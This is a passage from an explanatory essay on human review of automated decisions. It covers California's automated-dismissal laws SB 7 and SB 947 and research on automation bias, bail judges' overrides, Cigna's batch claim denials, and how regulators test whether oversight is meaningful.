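California restricted automated dismissals without first having a scandal on the scale of Robodebt. Its legislature passed one bill in 2025, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and another in 2026, which he signed. The legislature's records show where unions, business groups, local governments and ride-hailing companies each wanted the threshold, and what the unions gave up to get a law.

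### The first bill and the veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers or deactivate their accounts. An employer that relied primarily on a system would have needed a human reviewer to examine its output and gather any other relevant information, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. The bill covered independent contractors as well as employees. Employers would also have had to tell workers about a system at least 30 days before first using it for decisions about them, and could not have made customer ratings the system's main input.

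In his veto message (California State Senate, *Governor's Vetoes*, 2025), Newsom accepted that unregulated systems could harm workers. He objected to mandatory notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and to losing customer ratings as a way to reward good employees. He also wanted to see how well California's new privacy regulations worked before adding another law.

Newsom signed the second bill, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, three months before businesses have to comply with those regulations' rules on automated decisions. The results of those rules therefore can't explain why he changed his mind. A likelier explanation is that the second bill required much less of employers by the time it reached him.

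### The unions' case

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947. *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, gives the most memorable example in the bill's favour. A man named Diallo found that his pass would not let him into his office. His company had laid off his previous manager, who had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. The system ended the contract and locked him out of everything he used, and the company had him escorted from the building. His current manager could do nothing. The company took three weeks to find the cause, and Diallo lost his pay for that time. His colleagues became distant, and he eventually left.

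A person made the original mistake, but it lasted because nobody there had the power to overrule the system. The unions also pointed to drivers for Amazon Flex, a delivery app that penalizes workers for delays and can end their work automatically, even if a traffic jam or a locked gate caused the delay. These drivers have the same problem as Amira with her broken wrist, because the system has no record of the fact that matters.

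The federation cited a survey by ResumeBuilder, a CV-writing service, in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions about workers, such as raises and dismissals, and a fifth of those let it decide without human input. A commercial survey is weak evidence of how common this is. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) reports a 2024 national survey that suggests Black and Latino workers would suffer most from mistakes. Among Black workers, 63% said their workplaces used automated management, compared with 52% of Latino workers and 35% of white workers.

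### The employers' case

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said it understood concerns about firing people solely because of an automated tool, but it objected to how much work the bill demanded in other cases. The bill's March 2026 draft required an independent investigation whenever a system "assisted" with a decision, whether the system contributed 1% or 99% of the reasons.

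Suppose an employer's clocking-in system leads to 1,000 written warnings a year for lateness. If reviewers spent two hours investigating each one, they would need 2,000 hours, roughly a full-time job. If they spent five minutes checking each one against the attendance record, they would need about 83 hours. The employer could reasonably argue that reviewers would do more good by spending the extra time on dismissals.

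The coalition also had a strong objection to disclosure. The draft let workers see the evidence a reviewer gathered, which could include what colleagues had said in confidence. Witnesses who expect the accused to read their statements may refuse to give them, and the reviewer would then have to rely more on the software.

Uber and Lyft argued that the bill would endanger passengers because it barred them from relying mainly on customer ratings, even when the ratings came with reports of serious safety incidents. They also said it would undercut AB 1340, a 2025 law that lets their drivers unionise and requires the two sides to negotiate over deactivations and appeals.

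Cities and counties opposed the bill as employers. They said nobody had shown them examples of local governments misusing such systems, and that union contracts already let their staff appeal personnel decisions. Answering requests for data would also take time from their personnel and IT departments. Residents would face higher taxes or poorer services as a result, although most of them will never be disciplined as local government employees.

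### What each side got

The legislature narrowed SB 947 repeatedly. It had removed the limit on customer ratings by June, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947* (2026). It later removed contractors and deactivations from the bill, as successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027.

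| | Draft of March 2026 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| When must a person check the decision? | When a system assists with it | When the employer relies primarily on a system |
| What must the person do? | Investigate independently | Corroborate the decision, possibly from the system's own data |
| What can the worker obtain? | A copy of the data and the supporting evidence | A description of the data |
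| Who can enforce the rule? | The state, prosecutors, workers and their unions | The state and prosecutors |

Unions kept the ban on relying solely on an automated system. They also kept the requirement that a person act before a dismissal, which protects workers who would never appeal. The employer may not use the system's output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must tell the employee that it relied primarily on a system and name someone to contact.

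Employers got most of what they wanted on how much the person has to do. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner was idle for 40 minutes on three days. A reviewer who checks the scanner's log will find the three gaps and can corroborate the decision. The law does not require the reviewer to ask the packer's supervisor, who could have explained that the conveyor belt had broken down. An independent investigation would probably have included asking her supervisor.

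The law does not define "primarily", so an employer may argue that the software was only one reason among several. As in Colorado, the employer has to produce the evidence. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The penalty is only $500 per violation, though courts can award other remedies.

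The final law also leaves out many of the people in its supporters' examples. It doesn't cover Amazon Flex drivers, because they are contractors. Diallo might not have benefited either. The law covers only systems that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and a program that locks people out when their contracts lapse may use none of these. European law would treat both cases differently, because Article 22 can apply to a simple formula and the Platform Work Directive protects self-employed drivers.

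The Chamber still opposed the bill over compliance costs and penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), by contrast, declared victory. In Merchant's *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called it a breakthrough moment but said there was "much more to be done".

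### Workers and AI experts

The arguments in Sacramento came from organisations with a stake in the outcome. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) instead surveyed individual workers, asking 1,500 Americans in 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs between January and May 2025. Workers rated how much they wanted AI to do each task for them, after considering whether they enjoyed it and whether they feared losing their jobs. They also rated how much a person would need to collaborate with the AI, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (essential). In addition, 52 AI experts rated existing systems' ability to do the same 844 tasks.

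Workers were positive about automating 46% of the tasks, most often because it would free up time for more valuable work. They were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed or thought their jobs depended on, although both relationships were weak. Workers in the arts, design and media were positive about automating only 17% of tasks.

Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for 27% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level for 47.5%, and experts chose a higher level for the remaining tasks, about a quarter. Some workers would therefore hand over tasks that the experts thought AI could not yet do well alone.

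Shao and colleagues describe the workers' ratings as the level of involvement they wanted, but the workers were rating how much collaboration would be needed to complete the task effectively. So some of the disagreement may be about what AI can do rather than what people want from it. Among the 28% of workers who voiced concerns about using AI, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability and 23% feared losing their jobs. AI has also become much more capable since early 2025, so experts would probably now choose lower levels of involvement for many tasks.

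The survey leaves out the people affected by the work. A loan officer might be glad to hand over routine applications, or might want to keep them because the job depends on them, but neither answer shows what Amira would want.

### The people being judged

Applicants don't all agree either. In a 2025 study, 26 lay people set strict but varied limits on how much unfairness they would accept from a credit-rating system. The sample was tiny, and a limit on unfairness is different from a threshold for involving a person, but the study suggests that a bank could not find out what applicants want by asking a few of them.

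People may also be stricter when they imagine a system judging them. That could be why the job seekers described earlier preferred a human much more strongly than people considering someone else's bail did, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

### Why their interests differ

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same error rates. A wrongly dismissed worker loses wages immediately, while the employer pays for a replacement and may never learn that the dismissal was a mistake. The employer also pays for the reviewer. Each side therefore has a reason to prefer a different threshold, as Amira and her bank did when they put different values on a wrong refusal.

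Mistakes can also harm customers and colleagues. If a driver is dangerous, passengers are safer when the company acts immediately, and they lose little if it suspends an innocent driver by mistake. A drivers' union will care more about the harm to an innocent driver. Both views are reasonable, but if only one group decides, it will neglect the other's losses.

Supervisors and their employers may draw the line in different places because each wants to avoid blame. A supervisor may prefer that software make an unpleasant decision so she can tell the worker it was out of her hands. If she has to corroborate the decision, she becomes answerable for it and may want more time or the power to refuse. Her employer may want her signature so that the company has someone to blame.

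Professionals can also lose discretion or work. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists using software did far fewer readings and found no fewer cancers. Patients have good reason to welcome that, but radiologists might reasonably worry about having less work or about taking the blame alone for a missed cancer. Merchant reports that another of California's new laws keeps licensed health workers as the decision-makers in clinical settings. Patients also benefit when those workers catch the software's mistakes, but they don't share the workers' interest in keeping the work.

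Officials and citizens can also draw the line in different places. A benefits officer may want to keep making a decision because it needs experience, or because automation threatens the officer's job. A claimant who has waited six weeks might happily accept software that approves valid claims today, as long as a person considers any refusal.

### Whose threshold should count?

The people who bear the worst mistakes have the strongest claim to set a minimum for human involvement, because they have the most to lose and the deployer has the least reason to consider their losses. But they should not have the only say, because passengers, taxpayers and other applicants can lose out too. Experts can estimate how often a system fails, which everyone needs to know, but they can't work out from that how much a worker's lost wages should count against a reviewer's time.

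SB 947 sets minimum protections but lets unions bargain over them. A collective agreement can waive the law if it does so explicitly, covers pay and working conditions, and provides protection from "algorithmic management". A union could, for example, accept automatic warnings for lateness in return for a full investigation before any dismissal. Reviewers would then spend their time on the decisions workers care about most. The option to waive the law does nothing for employees without a union, and a majority of union members might trade away a protection that only a few need. Local governments worried that hospitals would have to bargain over systems they need to treat patients.

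A citizens' jury brings in people who are on neither side. Organisers choose a small group to reflect the wider public, give its members time to question experts and discuss the problem, and then ask them to vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two such juries in Britain, each with 18 members who met for five days to compare more accurate AI systems with systems that could better explain their decisions.

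The jurors favoured accuracy over explanation for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. For screening job applicants and for a criminal justice decision, they valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy. One reason was that an explanation helps people improve their prospects, as when a rejected applicant learns what to do differently. Another was that it helps people find and correct bias.

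The juries' votes show that a mixed group can set different priorities for different decisions after hearing the arguments. But the juries were choosing between kinds of AI, so their votes do not show when they would have required a person to decide. A jury on automated dismissals could consider warnings, suspensions and dismissals separately, with evidence from workers, employers and customers about how mistakes affect them. Legislators would still have to decide whether to follow the jury's advice.

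## Does the person put into the process really decide?

A union or a citizens' jury can win a rule that a person must decide, but the rule protects nobody if that person approves whatever the software suggests. Suppose Amira's bank has an officer decide every loan application. The officer sees that hers has a score of 38 and a recommendation to refuse, and signs the refusal. The bank records a human decision, and the record would look the same whether the officer thought hard about the case or would have signed anything.

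### Two ways to follow advice badly

Automation bias, or trusting the software too readily, can make an officer act on a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. Selective adherence, or following advice only when it fits what you already believe, is harder to notice. An officer who distrusts self-employed borrowers might accept Amira's low score at once but question the same score for a salaried teacher. Her record would show that she often disagreed with the software, but always in favour of people she already trusted.

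Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested for both in three Dutch experiments, two with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly and other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

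The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. When the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, 12.3% of participants followed the unfavourable prediction, compared with 8.6% otherwise. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. Among the civil servants the pattern was reversed, with 5.0% following the prediction when the teacher belonged to the minority and 8.3% otherwise. They took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade as people forget it.

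Comparing how people respond to advice from an algorithm and from an expert cannot show whether they defer too much to advice in general. An officer who would approve every recommendation from either source would show no automation bias in this test. The participants also had contrary evidence, and about nine in ten rejected the prediction. An officer who has only a score and an application form has much less reason to disagree.

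The point at which people see a system's advice affects their judgment too. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system, which they saw either before or after giving their own judgment. Incorrect support made their judgments less accurate, particularly when they saw it first. Amira's bank could therefore have officers record their own view before they see the score. This would take longer, mainly because officers would need to read the file to form a view.

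### Changing the answer and making it worse

A reviewer can also do harm by intervening. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American teenagers had ranked in a maths test. Each participant saw 20 short profiles and chose whether to get advice from a statistical model or from another person. Participants knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Some had to submit the advice unchanged, while others could adjust it.

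People who could not adjust the algorithm's advice chose to use it 66% of the time. The option to adjust it raised that by seven percentage points but made the predictions slightly worse, increasing the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants with this option changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not simply rubber-stamping them, but they did not focus on the worst errors. They adjusted 60% of the recommendations with the largest errors and 64% of the others, and they made smaller adjustments to those with the largest errors.

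The loss of accuracy was small. The participants were not experts, and they had no information that the model lacked. A teenager for whom the model's prediction was far off probably had an ordinary profile, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. The experiment is a good guide to cases where a reviewer has only the software's inputs, as many loan officers do. In the earlier cost formula, such a reviewer can make q larger than p, and the bank would then be paying for a review that adds mistakes.

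### Judges who overrode a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm scored the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override the recommendation, and did so in 18% of cases. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

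It is hard to tell whether those overrides were mistakes. A lenient judge releases more people, so more of them reoffend, even if she judges risk perfectly. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83 of every 100 defendants, they asked how the 83 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved.

The judge had jailed some of those 83, so nobody could see what they would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less by chance, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers used the behaviour of those judges' defendants to estimate how similar people jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. They got similar results with several methods.

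On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges could have done better by choosing at random whom to override.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in the data. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release was arrested for serious violence.

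Angelova and colleagues consider this evidence about the judges' reasons suggestive. Their estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise to identify reliably who belongs to the top 10%, so the court could not use them to let only its six best judges override the algorithm. The judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes. They had full authority but little time, and they might have done better or worse after a proper conversation with the defendant.

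A judge may also follow a recommendation without believing it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which judges received algorithmic bail recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) emphasises in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same, so the judges were not responding to new information about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. Warning such a judge about automation bias would do little good, because she may have read the file closely and decided that disagreeing was not worth the risk.

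### When staff caught the mistake

The best evidence for human review comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. A tool gives them a risk score for each report, but a glitch sometimes made it show the wrong score. Chouldechova and colleagues (2022) found that the workers' decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the county introduced it. But the workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong.

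Unlike the students in Zurich, the call workers had other information to check the score against, namely what the caller had said and the family's records. The study shows that people can notice errors in live cases, at least when they have their own source of information. It does not show that the workers made better decisions than a correctly working tool would have made alone.

### An experiment on parole decisions

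*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 Americans with no special expertise granted or denied parole in cases based on real criminal records. They made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers simulated the recommendations to be right exactly half the time.

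The advice influenced people's decisions, but its good and bad effects cancelled out, so accuracy hardly changed. It was 60.2% when people decided alone, 59.4% with the advice, and 59.8% with both the advice and the chart. People agreed with the advice 59% of the time. Together, the accuracy and agreement figures imply that people were right in about 68% of cases when the advice was right, but in only about 51% when it was wrong. Adding the chart reduced agreement to 57%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

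Daish and colleagues also report that the chart made decisions fairer, but luck could account for nearly all of the improvement. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates was 26.6 percentage points alone, 16.7 with the advice and 11.1 with the chart. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the advice and 32 with the chart. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that these unequal numbers would not matter, but luck produces bigger gaps when there are fewer decisions. An unbiased person who was right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32.

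### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off on the resulting refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

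At that speed, all 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. One minute on each would have taken 5,000 hours, enough to occupy 14 doctors full-time for the two months, and five minutes on each would have occupied about 72. The doctors were qualified and had the authority to approve a claim, so they would have satisfied a rule that required only a competent person with the power to disagree. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025) quotes Ben Green on the same difficulty among reviewers of Gmail account bans, who are "on a tight schedule".

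Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for common, low-cost tests and did not use AI. It also said that nobody was denied care, because the review came after treatment, though patients could still be left with the bill. If the claims were small and the list was sound, the earlier calculation might even support letting software refuse them. But Cigna should then have told patients that software made the decision, instead of having a doctor sign it.

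Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed, including claims about health plans that promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. At that stage, the judge had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling did not settle what the doctors had done.

Targets can have the same effect as a heavy workload. STAT, a health news site, reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary expected staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length its algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care and does not decide coverage. An employee may be free to disagree with the algorithm, but she will miss her target if she does so often.

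### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while most of the research suggests they can't.

If he is right, the rules can do more harm than having none. An agency might struggle to defend using an inaccurate system to decide who loses a benefit. Once it promises that a caseworker will check every result, the system looks acceptable, although it is no more accurate.

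*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that a reviewer's mere presence reassures people. The researchers asked 223 people about a city that used an algorithm to find illegal holiday rentals. Participants rated the decision-maker as more able and more benevolent when an official was involved than when the software acted alone, even though they had not seen the official correct anything. Those who thought the decision-maker more able also tended to consider the process fairer. Two earlier studies found no such difference, so the effect may depend on how researchers describe the official's role.

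Under the institutional oversight that Green prefers, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision before adopting it, and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. If the algorithm was untrustworthy or violated fundamental rights, the agency could not use it, even with a person checking the results. The agency would then publish its justification and could not use the algorithm until it had passed a democratic review.

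A requirement to justify the method in public would have worked well for Robodebt, because the Australian government would have had to explain why averaging people's income was lawful when its own lawyers had warned that it was not. A Centrelink officer checking individual debts could not have forced the government to do that.

Defenders of human review can point to the hotline workers and the best bail judges as proof that oversight sometimes works. Green can largely accept this, because he would allow oversight wherever there is evidence for it. A harder problem is that an institution approves a system before it knows who will apply. Even the best approval process cannot reveal that Amira broke her wrist, so she still needs someone she can reach. Public approval could also become a formality, because a committee with 200 algorithms to approve in a year might give the paperwork as little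 attention as Cigna's doctors give the claims.

The proposal also sets a higher standard for algorithms than for the officials they would replace. An agency whose staff make many mistakes could avoid the procedure by keeping its current process. Green's test would be fairer to applicants if agencies also had to publish how often their existing process produces errors.

### What regulators look for

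For human involvement to count as meaningful, both European and British regulators expect the reviewer to have authority and information, to be competent to judge the case, and to consider facts that the system did not. EU data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that oversight must be more than a token gesture. In its guidance, the ICO also expects reviewers to have enough time, and warns that their decisions may count as solely automated if they routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they assessed its output.

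Courts can apply this standard too. In 2023 Amsterdam's appeal court found that Uber's staff had little more than symbolic involvement in dismissing several drivers for suspected fraud. That is harder to prove than the complete absence of a person, which was the basis for the later fine on Uber.

A low override rate is the most obvious warning sign, but it can also mean that the software is rarely wrong. Suppose one bank's software is wrong in 2 cases out of 100 and its officers correct both. Another bank's software is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and its officers correct only 2. Both banks have an override rate of 2%. A high rate does not prove good review either, since the students in Zurich changed most of the recommendations and made them worse.

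| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each case | Reviews too quick for anyone to have read the file | A reviewer who reads the file and defers anyway |
| Override rate | Reviewers who never disagree | Whether they were right to agree or disagree |
| Written reasons | Disagreements based on irrelevant facts | Reasons invented to fit the software's answer |
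| Reviewer's own view, recorded before seeing the score | How far the score changes the decision | Mistakes that the reviewer and the software share |
| Planted mistakes | Whether reviewers catch known errors | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Later outcomes | Whether overrides improved on the system | What would have happened to people who were refused |

A record of disagreement is useful, but the way a deployer collects it can distort it. If an officer has to write a paragraph to overrule the software but only click a button to agree, she has an incentive to agree. The bank could avoid this by asking for a short reason in both cases, and that reason should refer to something other than the score. Under California's SB 947, a reviewer may be able to corroborate a dismissal from the system's own data, so a completed form would be poor evidence that anyone had looked further.

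Planting mistakes comes closest to measuring what a reviewer contributes. Amira's bank could slip 100 test files into an officer's work, 50 with a wrong recommendation and 50 with a right one. An officer who overrides 20 of the wrong recommendations and none of the right ones is catching errors, though she misses more than half. An officer who overrides 10 of each is guessing. Both override 20 of the 100 files, so the override rate alone would not distinguish them. Anthropic's test of people approving a coding agent's commands used much the same method.

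The EU's data protection authorities plan coordinated action on recruitment in 2027. Employers will be able to show them policies, training certificates and logs in which a recruiter approved each rejection. The authorities would learn more by sampling rejected applications and checking whether the recruiter opened each one, how long she had it open, and what she read besides the score.
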